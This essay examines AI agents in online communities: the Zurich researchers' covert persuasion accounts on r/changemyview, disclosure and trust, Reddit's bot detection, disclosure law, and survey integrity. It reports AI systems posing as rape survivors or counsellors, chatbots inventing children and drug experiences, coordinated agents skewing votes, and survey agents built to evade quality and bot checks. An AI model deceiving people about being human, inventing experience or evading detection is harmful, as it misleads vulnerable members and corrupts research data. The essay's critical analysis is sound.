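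The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked. Software first dropped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, language models received only the post. In the personalised treatment, they also received guesses about the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the author's last 100 posts and comments. The third treatment used a model with extra training on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. The system posted the reply after a random delay of around 15 minutes, presumably to make the timing look human.

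Personalised comments received a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The accounts also collected more than 10,000 comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation.

The AI comments probably did persuade more often than the average comment, but the draft's "three to six times" may be too high. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded every post that later disappeared, which left 478. If the three groups were about the same size, the comments on those 478 posts received roughly 70 deltas. Even if the discarded posts had produced none, 70 out of 1,061 is 6.6%, still about twice the human rate. The average comment may also be easy to beat, as many people reply without trying very hard. Personalising the comments was the most intrusive part of the experiment, yet the personalised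 comments did barely better than the generic ones, well within the margin of error.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* put the number of comments at more than 1,700. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the archive that moderators later released, which holds 1,532 comments from 33 accounts across five Reddit forums. The number of forums may partly explain why the archive's count is higher than the draft's.

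Many of the comments relied on invented identities or experiences. One account posed as a man who had survived statutory rape at 15, another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and another as a domestic violence shelter worker. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed some social, professional or experiential identity, and 65% appealed to first-hand experience. The researchers said they had reviewed every comment to make sure it was harmless. Evidently they didn't count a false claim to be a rape survivor as harm, so a statement that a person checked the comments can offer little assurance.

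The researchers wrote to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the posting had ended. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer, and told their members on 26 April. Their statement, the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), quotes the researchers' defence. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule on AI-generated comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The moderators answered that they would have refused if asked, and that people don't come to the forum "to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon".

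They asked the university to oppose publication, review how the study was approved, apologise publicly, supervise such research more closely, and require researchers to get moderators' permission before experimenting on a forum. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the ethics commission had authorised to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

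The chair of the ethics commission replied that the commission had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The commission promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before future experiments. It said it had no legal power to stop publication, and the university considered the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

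Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", said the company had banned the accounts, and announced formal legal demands. The university then said the researchers had decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers apologised to the forum's members and permanently stopped using the data.

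The forum prohibited undisclosed AI, Reddit's terms required users to follow the forum's rules, and the ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. But the committee's advice wasn't binding, and the researchers never asked permission from the people who could have refused it.

### Does the case for disclosure hold up?

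The moderators objected first on grounds of consent. People on r/changemyview give strangers their time, and sometimes share painful parts of their lives, on the understanding that the strangers are people. If that is false, they haven't agreed to the exchange they are in. The profiling made this worse. According to 404 Media, the model's prompt included the false claim that the users had given informed consent and donated their data.

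People who post in public under a pseudonym accept that they may not know who answers them, but they seem to treat whether the answer comes from a person or a program as a separate matter. *RealityTest* (2026) collected Reddit threads about this worry, including several from dating forums where people wondered whether their match was a bot. To test how people react when they do know, Oda and colleagues gave small awards to Reddit users from two accounts, one made to look like a typical person's and one whose messages began "I'm a bot, beep boop". Recipients were significantly more likely to write back to the apparent person. An agent that conceals that it is a bot therefore takes away a choice that at least some people would use.

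Telling people that a participant is an AI doesn't always change the discussion much. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) had groups of four or five people discuss AI in healthcare in a chatroom for ten minutes. In some groups, a bot raised three arguments that nobody had made. In the larger of two experiments, with 2,611 participants, groups without the bot averaged 15.4 distinct arguments, compared with 17.4 when the bot was called "Moderator" and 16.6 when it was called "AI Moderator". The difference between the two bots wasn't statistically significant, though the label may still have a small effect.

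A labelled bot can therefore be useful in a discussion, and researchers can study one with willing participants. Such studies can't settle how persuasive a hidden AI is, which is what the r/changemyview team wanted to know, but the value of a question doesn't give anyone the right to experiment on people who would have refused. The consent argument is weaker when a contribution requires little of the reader. Someone who looks up the year a bridge opened probably doesn't mind who typed it, as long as it is right.

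*Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) uses the term "calibrated" for trust that matches what AI can reliably do. Disclosure should help people calibrate their trust, but the word "AI" covers both reliable agents and unreliable ones. The label can also lower people's opinion of work even when the work itself is the same, which is not calibration. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty, novelty and meaning when the label credited AI.

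*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* provides better evidence because it looked at what readers did after seeing a disclosure. It compared news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure, or a detailed account of how the newsroom had used AI. Both kinds of disclosure made readers check sources more often, but only the detailed kind lowered trust. The study had just 40 participants, so these findings are tentative, but editors on a site like Wikipedia would welcome more source-checking. The findings also suggest keeping the note on each contribution short and putting the details on the agent's profile, where people who want them can look.

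Disclosure also lets a community enforce its other rules. A community can't hold bots to a speed limit, or keep a discussion for people, without knowing which accounts are bots. Operators who plan to break the rules won't disclose their bots, but a duty to disclose still helps because it makes hiding a bot an offence in itself. The r/changemyview moderators could lock all of the AI accounts' comments because the accounts were undisclosed, without having to show that any particular comment was false or badly argued.

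A "bot" label alone does very little for accountability. Someone has to be reachable, able to stop the agent, and exposed to some consequence. In the Zurich case, the moderators never published the researchers' names and removed comments that speculated about them, but their complaint to the university still led to an investigation and a warning. Having an institution that would respond mattered more than having a name. For a hobbyist with no institution behind them, the nearest equivalent is probably a long-standing account they would be sorry to lose.

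Jaidka and Ahmed think disclosure mandates alone won't be enough, because the accounts persuaded readers by building credibility. They relied more on authority and outside citations than human commenters did. An AI label would have discredited the invented biographies, since no reader would believe that a bot had been a victim at 15. But it would have done much less to stop readers from trusting a confident citation that nobody had checked. To judge such a citation, the community needs to know how thoroughly a person checked the comment, or needs someone to check it again.

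### What honesty can cost

The best-supported objection to disclosure is that it reduces trust. In 13 experiments reported in *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that disclosing AI use made others trust a person less. The experiments covered various roles, such as supervisors, subordinates and professors, and tasks ranging from analytics to art. Schilke and Reimann attribute the effect to lower perceived legitimacy, meaning roughly that using AI seemed a less proper way to do the work. The loss of trust occurred whether or not participants already suspected AI use.

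Other results are more mixed. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* cites similar penalties for news but effects in both directions for advertising, all from American, Dutch and British samples. In the experiment on research abstracts by Akpinar and colleagues, disclosure raised trust, apparently because readers who saw no disclosure focused on guessing where the text came from. Schilke and Reimann's finding about suspicion doesn't fit the idea that disclosure hurts when readers suspect nothing and helps when they were already wondering. The setting may matter more. These experiments are about people who used AI, so an account openly run by an agent may get a different reception.

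*Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes the "Replicant Effect", in which the penalty appears when readers believe that some of the content is AI-generated and some isn't. Most volunteer communities now fit that description. If the effect holds there, reliable labels would also help human posters somewhat, because readers would have less reason to suspect unlabeled posts.

A common reply to the objection is that hiding is riskier. In a summary from the University of Arizona, the findings suggest that being exposed later erodes trust even more than disclosing. As advice to a self-interested operator, this is weaker than it sounds. Suppose disclosure costs one unit of trust and exposure costs two. Hiding is then the better bet whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. The r/changemyview draft reports that no user ever raised the suspicion that its comments came from AI. (That overstates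 how well the accounts passed. The moderators had to reassure members that Rule 3 wouldn't stop them discussing the fake accounts, which implies that it normally limits such talk.)

An operator has no claim to trust that depends on readers not knowing a program wrote the comment. If people would have given the comment less weight had they known, the operator got their agreement by withholding something they cared about. This doesn't settle the case of an editor who undoes a correct date merely because a bot entered it. In that case, the operator can point to the source and say that someone opened it, and the community would do well to judge the edit on that basis.

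Disclosure can also expose operators to harassment, particularly if their bots deal with contentious topics, and many good contributors have never given their real names. A stable pseudonym with a working inbox is enough for most complaints, and a platform can hold further details privately for serious ones. A company needs less privacy than a person, and hiding its name mainly hides its interest in the discussion.

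The incentive to hide is strongest where communities ban every agent that discloses what it is. Suppose a forum has 100 agents and 60 of them disclose. The moderators remove all 60 and catch a quarter of the other 40. The 30 that remain are all hidden, and an operator thinking of joining can see that hiding worked better. Disclosure can be awkward even without a ban. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a fact-checking bot on YouTube whose profile said it was an AI agent. YouTube removed many of its first comments, and the developers did not know whether the links or the disclosure was the cause. They dropped the links, posted less often and kept the profile description, after which more comments stayed up. Some users still seemed put off by the label.

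A ban on agents can still make sense. In the imaginary forum, it removed 70 of 100 agents, and members who wanted to talk to people had more of the conversations they came for. Honest operators who read the rule beforehand will mostly stay away, as intended. But a community that would welcome some agents has a problem if it treats disclosed and hidden ones alike. It could give disclosed agents somewhere to work, such as a weekly thread or a list of suggestions, correct their mistakes before excluding them, and keep immediate bans for concealment. Even operators who care only about staying on the site would then have some reason to be honest.

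### What Reddit can detect

All of this depends on how often hidden agents get caught. To spot them, moderators mostly rely on the text, the profile and the posting history. Some Reddit moderators interviewed for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) already saw AI use as ranging from harmless to serious, and had to judge it case by case. Others made no such distinctions. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts gave that forum's position as "you are not allowed to use AI in this subreddit, you will be banned".

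Groups of people can detect AI-generated media better than chance. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied r/RealOrAI, where members vote on whether pictures and videos are real. On posts where the submitter knew the answer, the community was right 72% of the time. When it was wrong, it tended to call real media fake, and this tendency grew over the year as members became more suspicious.

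That level of accuracy is too low to justify bans. Suppose 5% of a forum's posts are AI-generated, in line with the Reddit estimate that Gilbert cites, and moderators judge both AI and human posts with 72% accuracy. Out of 1,000 posts, they would catch 36 of the 50 AI posts and wrongly flag 266 of the 950 human ones, so almost nine in ten accusations would be false. Real moderators scrutinize only posts that seem odd, and text is different from pictures, so they are surely more accurate than this. But when most members are honest, even moderators who are fairly good at spotting AI will make many false accusations.

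Gilbert recalls a case in which members accused a famous historian with a long record on AskHistorians of using AI. The moderators there now remove all public accusations. Members can appeal a mistaken ban, but by then they are already upset, and the appeal takes up more of the moderators' time. A forum that wants to punish undisclosed AI use should probably ask the member first and look for evidence beyond style, such as invented sources or dozens of long answers within an hour.

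Reddit's staff can detect more than its volunteer moderators can. A spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the Zurich accounts before the researchers came forward. The moderators' statement is consistent with this, since it lists 13 of the 33 accounts in the later archive as still active and notes that Reddit had already removed others. But Reddit removed them without warning the forum that it was the site of an experiment, so the moderators responsible for the discussion didn't have the company's evidence.

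Since 31 March 2026, Reddit has put an "App" label on the profiles of accounts that use automation in permitted ways. Programs built with Reddit's developer tools are labelled "Developer Platform App", according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Other operators can register their bots, and Reddit also labels some that it identifies. Reddit encourages operators to keep separate accounts for automation and personal use. It also removes around 100,000 accounts a day.

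If an unlabelled account shows signs of automation, Reddit may ask for confirmation that a person is behind it, and may restrict the account if it gets none. The methods so far are passkeys and Face ID, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit has also considered the face-scanning service World ID and government ID checks by outside companies. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, says the aim is to confirm that a person exists without learning who it is, which partly answers the worry about exposed identities.

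A passkey shows that someone was holding the device at that moment. It doesn't show who wrote the last 50 comments, and a person can pass the check and then hand the account back to an agent. Reddit isn't trying to stop people from writing with AI. Huffman called such writing annoying but expects it to be part of how people communicate, and each forum may set its own standard.

Social Media Today quotes Huffman's promise that "If you see that label, you know you're interacting with a machine". But an account without the label may belong to a person, a person pasting from a chatbot, or an agent that Reddit hasn't caught. The label discloses only that an account is automated. Reddit wants registered developers' contact details for its own use, but a moderator who wants to know a bot's purpose, or whether anyone checks its posts, still has to make a rule requiring that information.

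In October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource stopped trying to sort good AI use from bad and barred any project that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI", Zorz reports. They also added requirements that are easier to check. A project must be at least a year old and actively maintained, with an approved open-source licence, an existing community and about three contributors. The person posting it needs a Reddit account at least a year old with a substantial record. Registered nonprofits can skip some of these minimums with prior approval.

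Moderators can't observe whether a project's code was written with AI, so they use these requirements as a proxy, which excludes the wrong people. One developer had maintained a package for nine years without any AI, and more than 300 people had starred it on GitHub, but it no longer qualifies because nobody else contributes. A project full of generated code could still qualify after a year if it had three contributors and none of them mentioned AI. More than a dozen commenters asked whether the rule now excluded the Linux kernel, since Linus Torvalds uses AI in work on it. The moderator who announced the policy conceded that there was no "objective" way to apply it.

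The rules affected people who don't speak English most. They are told to find another community, because the moderators can't distinguish a post that AI wrote from one that AI translated. A disclosure would normally deal with this. The developer could write "I wrote this in Portuguese and a program translated it" and attach the original. That isn't proof, but it gives a moderator the original to compare with the post, and it treats the developer as honest until there is a reason not to. Another of the forum's moderators, who had learned of the changes only from notifications, objected publicly to the language rule.

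The moderators' workload is a valid excuse, up to a point. They estimated that about 20 people a day would write to ask for exceptions, which at five minutes each would take more than an hour and a half. So they permanently ban anyone who asks after trying to post. That saves time, but it punishes people for raising a problem openly, while someone who doesn't mention the AI runs a smaller risk.

### What the law requires

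Law could relieve moderators of some of this, but the two best-known disclosure laws cover only some cases. Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, companies that supply AI systems meant to deal directly with people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. Suppliers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a way that software can detect. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

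Under the 2024 Act, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying only the marking duty, and only for systems already on the market, so a community that plans to rely on those marks should check which date applies to each system.

The r/changemyview accounts would fit the duty about direct contact fairly well, because commenters had no obvious way to tell what they were. But the experiment took place before that duty applied, and the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. The Act's duties are harder to apply to much of what agents do in volunteer communities. An agent that corrects a date on a wiki, for example, may never talk to anyone. The duty to disclose published text falls on "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, presumably including many of the hobbyists who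 run bots on forums. The exception for reviewed text also does not specify how careful the review must be, which is often what volunteers most want to know.

California's bot law, as enacted in 2018, is much narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity only when the aim is to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot does not break the law. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or nearly all, produced without a person, and it imposes no duty on platforms.

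A bot that poses as a happy customer in a Reddit thread would break this law. The Zurich accounts probably wouldn't have, since they sold nothing and mostly argued about general opinions, and a lawyer could also have cited a researcher's review of each comment in their defense. The law doesn't cover an undisclosed agent that rewrites Wikipedia articles about bridges.

AI companies' terms fill a little of the gap. Jaidka and Ahmed note that OpenAI's usage policies require disclosure when people interact with an automated system. But a moderator isn't a party to that contract and can do little beyond reporting the account. Neither law gives volunteers a general right to know who operates an agent, what it is for or which model it runs on. A community that wants this information, or wants to know whether anyone opened the cited book, has to ask for it in its own rules.

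## Contributions that must come from a person

An agent can disclose everything about itself, get its facts right, and still offer something a community can't use. Someone who asks what chemotherapy feels like wants to hear from a person who has been through it, and labelling an agent's answer doesn't meet that need.

Human-only contributions are those whose value depends on a person having made them. One way to recognise them is to ask whether a clearly labelled, error-free AI version would still serve the community's purpose. A corrected date in a Wikipedia article would, but a first-hand account of an illness wouldn't, because an agent would have to make it up. Neither would an answer to a survey of people's opinions, or a vote, even if the agent voted as a sensible member would have.

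Communities also reserve some contributions for people because they prefer to. For example, r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for fiction, bans AI, and an operator should respect that. Another forum might welcome AI-written stories, since they are still stories. Votes are different, because no forum can find out what its members want by counting agents' votes.

### Speaking from experience

*AI chatbots are intruding into online communities* (Fiesler, 2024) describes two false replies that a chatbot posted in online groups. In April 2024, a parent asked a private Facebook group whether anyone with a gifted and disabled child had experience of New York City's public schools. The chatbot replied that it had such a child and described a particular school. In a group near Boston where people swap things they no longer need, it offered someone a "gently used" camera and a nearly new air conditioner,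 neither of which existed. At the time, the chatbot run by Meta, Facebook's owner, would answer in some groups if a member tagged it or if a question had gone an hour without a reply. Group admins could turn it off.

Fiesler, who studies online communities, thinks we should expect such replies from a language model trained on millions of group posts. The most likely answer in a parenting group begins with the writer's own child, and in a giveaway group it is an offer. If that is right, the better a model imitates a support group, the more often it will invent experiences, unless someone has trained or instructed it not to.

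The chatbot's information about the school may well have been correct, but the parent could have found much of it on the school's website. The parent had asked other parents because they might know what the website leaves out, and the reply's opening line led readers to expect that kind of knowledge.

*Follow the Rules (or Not)* measured how well replies by the model GPT-4 followed the norms of five Reddit forums on recovery from opioid misuse. The researchers collected 17,341 requests for help written before ChatGPT existed and had GPT-4 reply to each, but didn't post the replies. They drew up a list of norms from the forums' written rules, a comparison of upvoted and downvoted comments, and 61 earlier papers. A second model, Llama 3, judged whether each reply followed each norm, and people checked its judgements on 50 replies per norm.

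One norm is to share your own experience. Llama 3 labelled 30% of GPT-4's replies as sharing personal experience. In one, GPT-4 wrote that it had come off Suboxone, a medicine for opioid addiction. In another, it wrote that it had started on 2 mg and found that rather high, and it advised the reader to try less.

The 30% is probably an overestimate, because Llama 3 sometimes counted a phrase like "I completely understand your frustration" as a claim of experience. The prompt also asked for a reply that could be offered on the forum and did not tell GPT-4 to identify itself as AI, so in effect GPT-4 was ghostwriting for a member. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one with clear instructions would presumably invent fewer experiences. Even a few per cent would be too many where a reader might change a dose because of an invented experience.

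An operator who tells an agent to follow all of a community's norms will get a bad result, because one of those norms is sharing personal experience, which is good behavior for human members but a lie when an agent does it. Citing sources is also a norm on these forums, and an agent can follow it honestly, but only 5% of GPT-4's replies did, mostly with vague references to "research". About 35% broke the norm against prescriptive guidance, such as telling people what dose to take. Invented experience makes such advice more dangerous, because readers have good reason to listen to someone who has taken the drug.

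### Passing on what others know

An agent can still take part in a support group that is willing to have it. Suppose someone asks how long tiredness lasts after stopping a medicine. A labelled agent could link to a health service's page and give the range stated there. It could also link to four earlier threads and report that three members had felt tired for weeks and one for months. The reader can check the page and write to the people in the threads. The agent shouldn't write "it took me about six weeks", or "we've all been there", which also implies personal experience. It also shouldn't blend the four accounts into the story of one typical patient, because that patient would be made up even if every detail came from a real post.

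It is less clear whether sympathy must come from a person. An agent that writes "That sounds exhausting" claims nothing about its own past, and from a labelled account the reply seems harmless. Fiesler, who has type 1 diabetes and follows groups where parents of newly diagnosed children ask for help, writes that it would be "borderline cruel" for a chatbot to offer empathy while claiming to have cared for a diabetic child. Most of the cruelty seems to come from inventing the child. Sympathy from a model can also be perfunctory. The experts who reviewed GPT-4's replies noticed that it often acknowledged the person's distress in a phrase and then moved straight to a list of things to do.

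A decent argument for letting agents do more is that a chatbot answers immediately, while someone who posts at three in the morning may wait hours for a person to reply. If the chatbot's answer comforts them, it can seem fussy to ask who wrote it.

Some evidence comes from House086, China's largest online forum for lymphoma patients and their caregivers. In *Catch the Patient, Not the AI*, Feng He (2026) analysed 337 threads there that mentioned AI, all from after ChatGPT's release. A language model extracted each thread's details, and the author checked them alone. Members had typically asked a chatbot about a scan or a treatment and then brought its answer to the forum, and AI wasn't posing as a patient in these threads.

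In about 17% of the threads, the person who brought up AI described being overwhelmed by it. One young caregiver showed a chatbot a parent's radiology report before any diagnosis was confirmed, and it replied that survival was unlikely. Other members described their own fear and how they got through treatment, and some said AI had given them frightening readings too. The caregiver decided to wait for the pathology results and a specialist.

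In 82% of the threads, members responded at least partly to what the poster wanted. In 73%, nobody commented on the AI. Even when posters asked for help weighing conflicting sources, which nearly always included a chatbot's answer, members didn't mention the AI 71% of the time. They talked about the illness and their own experiences.

These posters already had a chatbot and still sought out people. Keeping agents out of such conversations therefore deprives members of little, since they can still use a chatbot on their own. If AI replies fill the group, members lose replies from people, which they can't easily get elsewhere. Patients who were content with the chatbot and never posted don't appear in the study, so their number is unknown. Some uses also suit a private chatbot better. One member had uploaded embarrassing photographs for monitoring bowel movements, which they would not have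 felt comfortable sending to a doctor.

People who have lived through an illness can still misread someone else's test results. In one thread, a patient was terrified by a chatbot's reading of a low laboratory value, and a member suggested that the AI had misread the report. Feng He checked the uploaded image and found that the value was abnormal. An agent labelled as an AI would have helped by pointing to the value and the normal range, without pretending to be ill.

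The forum also had an account that kept recommending the same two AI tools in nearly identical posts that had little to do with the threads they appeared in. It posted more than 80% of all mentions of those tools. Members mostly ignored it, but its posts would have badly misled anyone who counted mentions to find out which tools patients liked.

### One operator, many voices

When ten members of a forum agree, a reader learns their argument and also that it convinced ten people. If one operator's agents wrote all ten posts, the argument may be sound, but it hasn't convinced ten people. So it isn't enough for each agent to state a defensible view.

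Replacing members with copies of one agent can make a group's votes less accurate. Suppose each member judges some type of question correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of 11 members will then be right about 75% of the time. If 11 copies of an agent that is also right 60% of the time replace them, and the copies always agree, the vote will be right only 60% of the time. Real members influence one another, so 75% is optimistic, and agents with different instructions won't always agree. But agents that share a model and an operator will tend to make the same mistakes, and members can't tell this from the vote count.

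Votes also divide up power. Members of a wiki vote on its rules because they do the work and have to live with the result. An operator who is a member already has a vote, and ten agents would give that person eleven. If members oppose a proposal by 22 to 18, ten agents voting in favour create a 28 to 22 majority for it without any member changing their mind. Weighing arguments as well as numbers, as Wikipedia's editors do, reduces this distortion. But whoever sums up a discussion still has to judge how widely people share a view, and agents' votes are not evidence of that.

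Labelling the agents would let a moderator leave them out of the count, but they might still influence members who read what they write. *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a group of agents can create a sense of what is normal among people who know the group isn't real. Participants read about the charity Save the Children and chose how much of their $5 payment to donate. They then discussed donating with five agents, which followed partly scripted persuasive arguments, and chose again. Some participants talked with agents similar to them in ethnicity, gender, age and occupation, while the rest talked with agents that had different identities.

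With similar agents, the average donation rose from $0.23 to $1.04, and 8 of 13 people gave more than before. With dissimilar agents, it rose from $0.16 to $0.38, and 4 of 16 gave more. People in the first group also reported more peer pressure and a stronger sense that donating was normal and expected. One participant said of the five chatbots, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same."

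All 29 participants in this pilot talked to agents, so some of the increase may have come from thinking about the charity for longer or being asked twice. The comparison between similar and dissimilar agents is better evidence, because Feng and colleagues assigned people to the two groups at random. It suggests that an operator who gives agents the backgrounds of a forum's typical members will make them more persuasive, even if everybody knows they are agents. Donating to a children's charity is benign, but the same method could make members feel that everyone wants a moderator to resign.

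An operator can still contribute arguments, as the labelled bot did in the chatroom experiments by Vuk and colleagues. A reasonable norm would let one operator's agents make an argument once, under a label, if the community allows agents in the discussion at all. They shouldn't vote, post "I agree", or repeat the point from a second account. An operator who passes several accounts off as independent people carries out a Sybil attack, which can also inflate reputation scores.

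If fifty members each send an agent to vote, the votes are still the members' own decisions as long as each member has read the proposal and told the agent how to vote. If the agents choose for themselves from what they know about their users, the result is closer to one model's guess repeated fifty times.

### Research that needs human answers

Researchers who study people also need independent human judgement, and have tested how well they can protect it. For years, many recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where Amazon's customers paid people a few cents at a time for tasks that computers couldn't do. Jeff Bezos once called it "artificial artificial intelligence", according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. The marketplace closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical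 Turk is no longer available* (2026). Prolific, which recruits people specifically for research, is still open. Such sites pay their participants, but citizen-science projects ask volunteers for similar judgements.

A researcher who asks 500 people whether a rule is fair wants to know what people think, including those who are confused or careless. A language model's answer isn't evidence of that, even if it is more thoughtful. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026) that chatbots beat humans on nearly all of the data-quality measures in a study he led. Selecting respondents only on those measures would therefore favor chatbots over people.

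The problem began with people who used AI to do their tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. The practice has remained common. In a 2024 survey on Prolific, 34% of participants admitted to using AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a more recent Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, though some of them surely had innocent reasons.

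Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that completed whole surveys without human help. The agent had an invented identity, with an age, income, education and home state, and remembered its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. To test it against standard quality checks, Westwood ran it 300 times on each of 20 questions designed to catch inattentive respondents. It failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also got past most of the checks meant to expose machines.

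The agent's answers were reassuringly coherent. When given an identity over 65, it reported an average of about three children and no hours at children's sports events, presumably because the children would have grown up. But the children were invented, and the data recorded only the model's predictions about people that age. The agent could also usually guess what a study was about. In two versions of a well-known experiment on support for military strikes, it named the purpose correctly in 85% and 96% of runs. An agent that can guess the hypothesis may give answers that confirm it, and a researcher could mistake those answers for a finding about people.

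Opinion polls are vulnerable for the same reason as forum votes. Westwood calculated how many fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls were close and averaged about 1,600 respondents, and 10 to 52 fake answers would have been enough, depending on the poll. Nobody had inserted fake answers into these polls.

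Critics accept that an agent can fill in a survey but doubt that many do. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that completing a survey from a link is much easier than remaining on a panel, where an account has to pass identity checks and build up a history without arousing suspicion. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code, so others can't test the claims. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, which is a reason for caution, but their distinction is sound.

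Prolific also funded *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a pre-registered survey of 5,200 people recruited through 13 sources. Fewer than 1% of the answers from 12 of the sources looked automated, against about 16% from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were so poor that they probably came from old-fashioned scripts rather than AI agents. Westwood, who had declined to take part, told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders couldn't check its detection tool.

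Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, answered part of that objection by publishing their materials and testing their methods on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some of the 12 tests were useless because more than 16% of these verified humans failed them. The five best tests together flagged only 2.4% of the humans. On seven online platforms, the share flagged ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Prolific's share wasn't significantly different from the verified humans' share. People taking the survey online may also fail a test by pasting in text they looked up, so 41% isn't a direct count of agents.

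There were enough flagged answers to change a result. Mechanical Turk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33 when asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, while people tested in person gave an average of 0.86. After Zhang and colleagues removed the flagged answers, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average.

One agent, whose designer knew all of the tests in advance, evaded every test it attempted. It cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, and it took almost three times as long as a person. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would run it to make money. Cost is much less of a barrier to someone who wants to change the result. At that price, even the 52 fake answers needed to change the result of Westwood's least vulnerable poll would cost about $324. Getting 52 accounts onto a panel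 and having the pollster select them would be harder, so panels probably protect themselves better by controlling who can join than by testing answers afterwards.

Prolific currently bars participants from using AI tools unless the researcher explicitly asks them to, and the data must be "genuinely yours", according to its *Can I use AI assistance tools in my submission?*. The company introduced a check for AI-written answers to open questions in May 2025 and another for agents completing whole studies in February 2026, according to its *Authenticity checks*. Both checks examine how someone completes a study, not the opinions they express. Prolific says it wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine submissions, so a researcher should look at a flagged submission before rejecting it.

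Much bad data still comes from people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes suspected bots that turned out to be people abroad with little English, answering surveys for the money. Their answers are useless because a person who can't understand a question isn't giving a judgement on it. This kind of research needs human respondents who also understand the questions.

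### Hard cases

Suppose a man who can't use his hands tells an agent what happened to him, and the agent types it up and posts it in a support group. The experience and the decision to share it are his, so he is an AI-assisted contributor and still the author, as he would be with a human scribe. The agent can fix his spelling. But if he dictates "the new tablets made me sick for two weeks" and the agent adds sleepless nights and a worried wife, the agent has invented those details, even if they are likely.

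He would have more trouble with a survey. A check that looks at how someone completes a study could flag his agent as an impostor, even though every answer is his own. People like him may be overrepresented among the six in a thousand who are falsely flagged, and a low average rate wouldn't reveal it. Prolific's *100 Human Campaign Terms and Conditions*, which set the eligibility rules for a promotion, exclude any study that tells participants to use AI or "assistive technology". The exclusion applies to researchers' instructions and doesn't bar disabled people from taking part, but it shows how easily a rule against agents can also cover tools that some people need. Researchers and moderators could let such participants explain their setup beforehand, and normally take their word for it.

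Machine translation raises fewer problems in most communities. A woman who posts a translation of her own account of her treatment is still speaking from experience, and her vote is still hers if she read the proposal in translation. Research on language is an exception. If researchers are studying which words people choose to describe pain, a translated answer contains some words the person didn't choose, so the researchers need to know it was translated or exclude it.

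An agent can also truthfully report something it did. "I ran the tests on version 3.2 and four of them failed" is useful whether a person or an agent ran the tests, as long as they were run. The agent can attach the log and the exact commands so that others can repeat them. An agent that writes "I've used this library for years and never had a problem" is again inventing personal experience. The number of reports can mislead here too. If twenty agents on identical machines confirm a bug, the maintainer has learned about only one setup, so the operator should file one report.

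The last case is an agent that classifies galaxies in Galaxy Zoo, a citizen-science project where volunteers sort pictures of galaxies by shape. Many people see each picture, and astronomers use the share who chose each answer to judge how clear the shape is. Suppose 24 of 40 volunteers (60%) call a galaxy a spiral. If ten agents running on the same model then all choose "spiral", the share rises to 34 of 50 (68%). The shape now looks clearer than it is, because what is effectively one opinion has been counted ten times.

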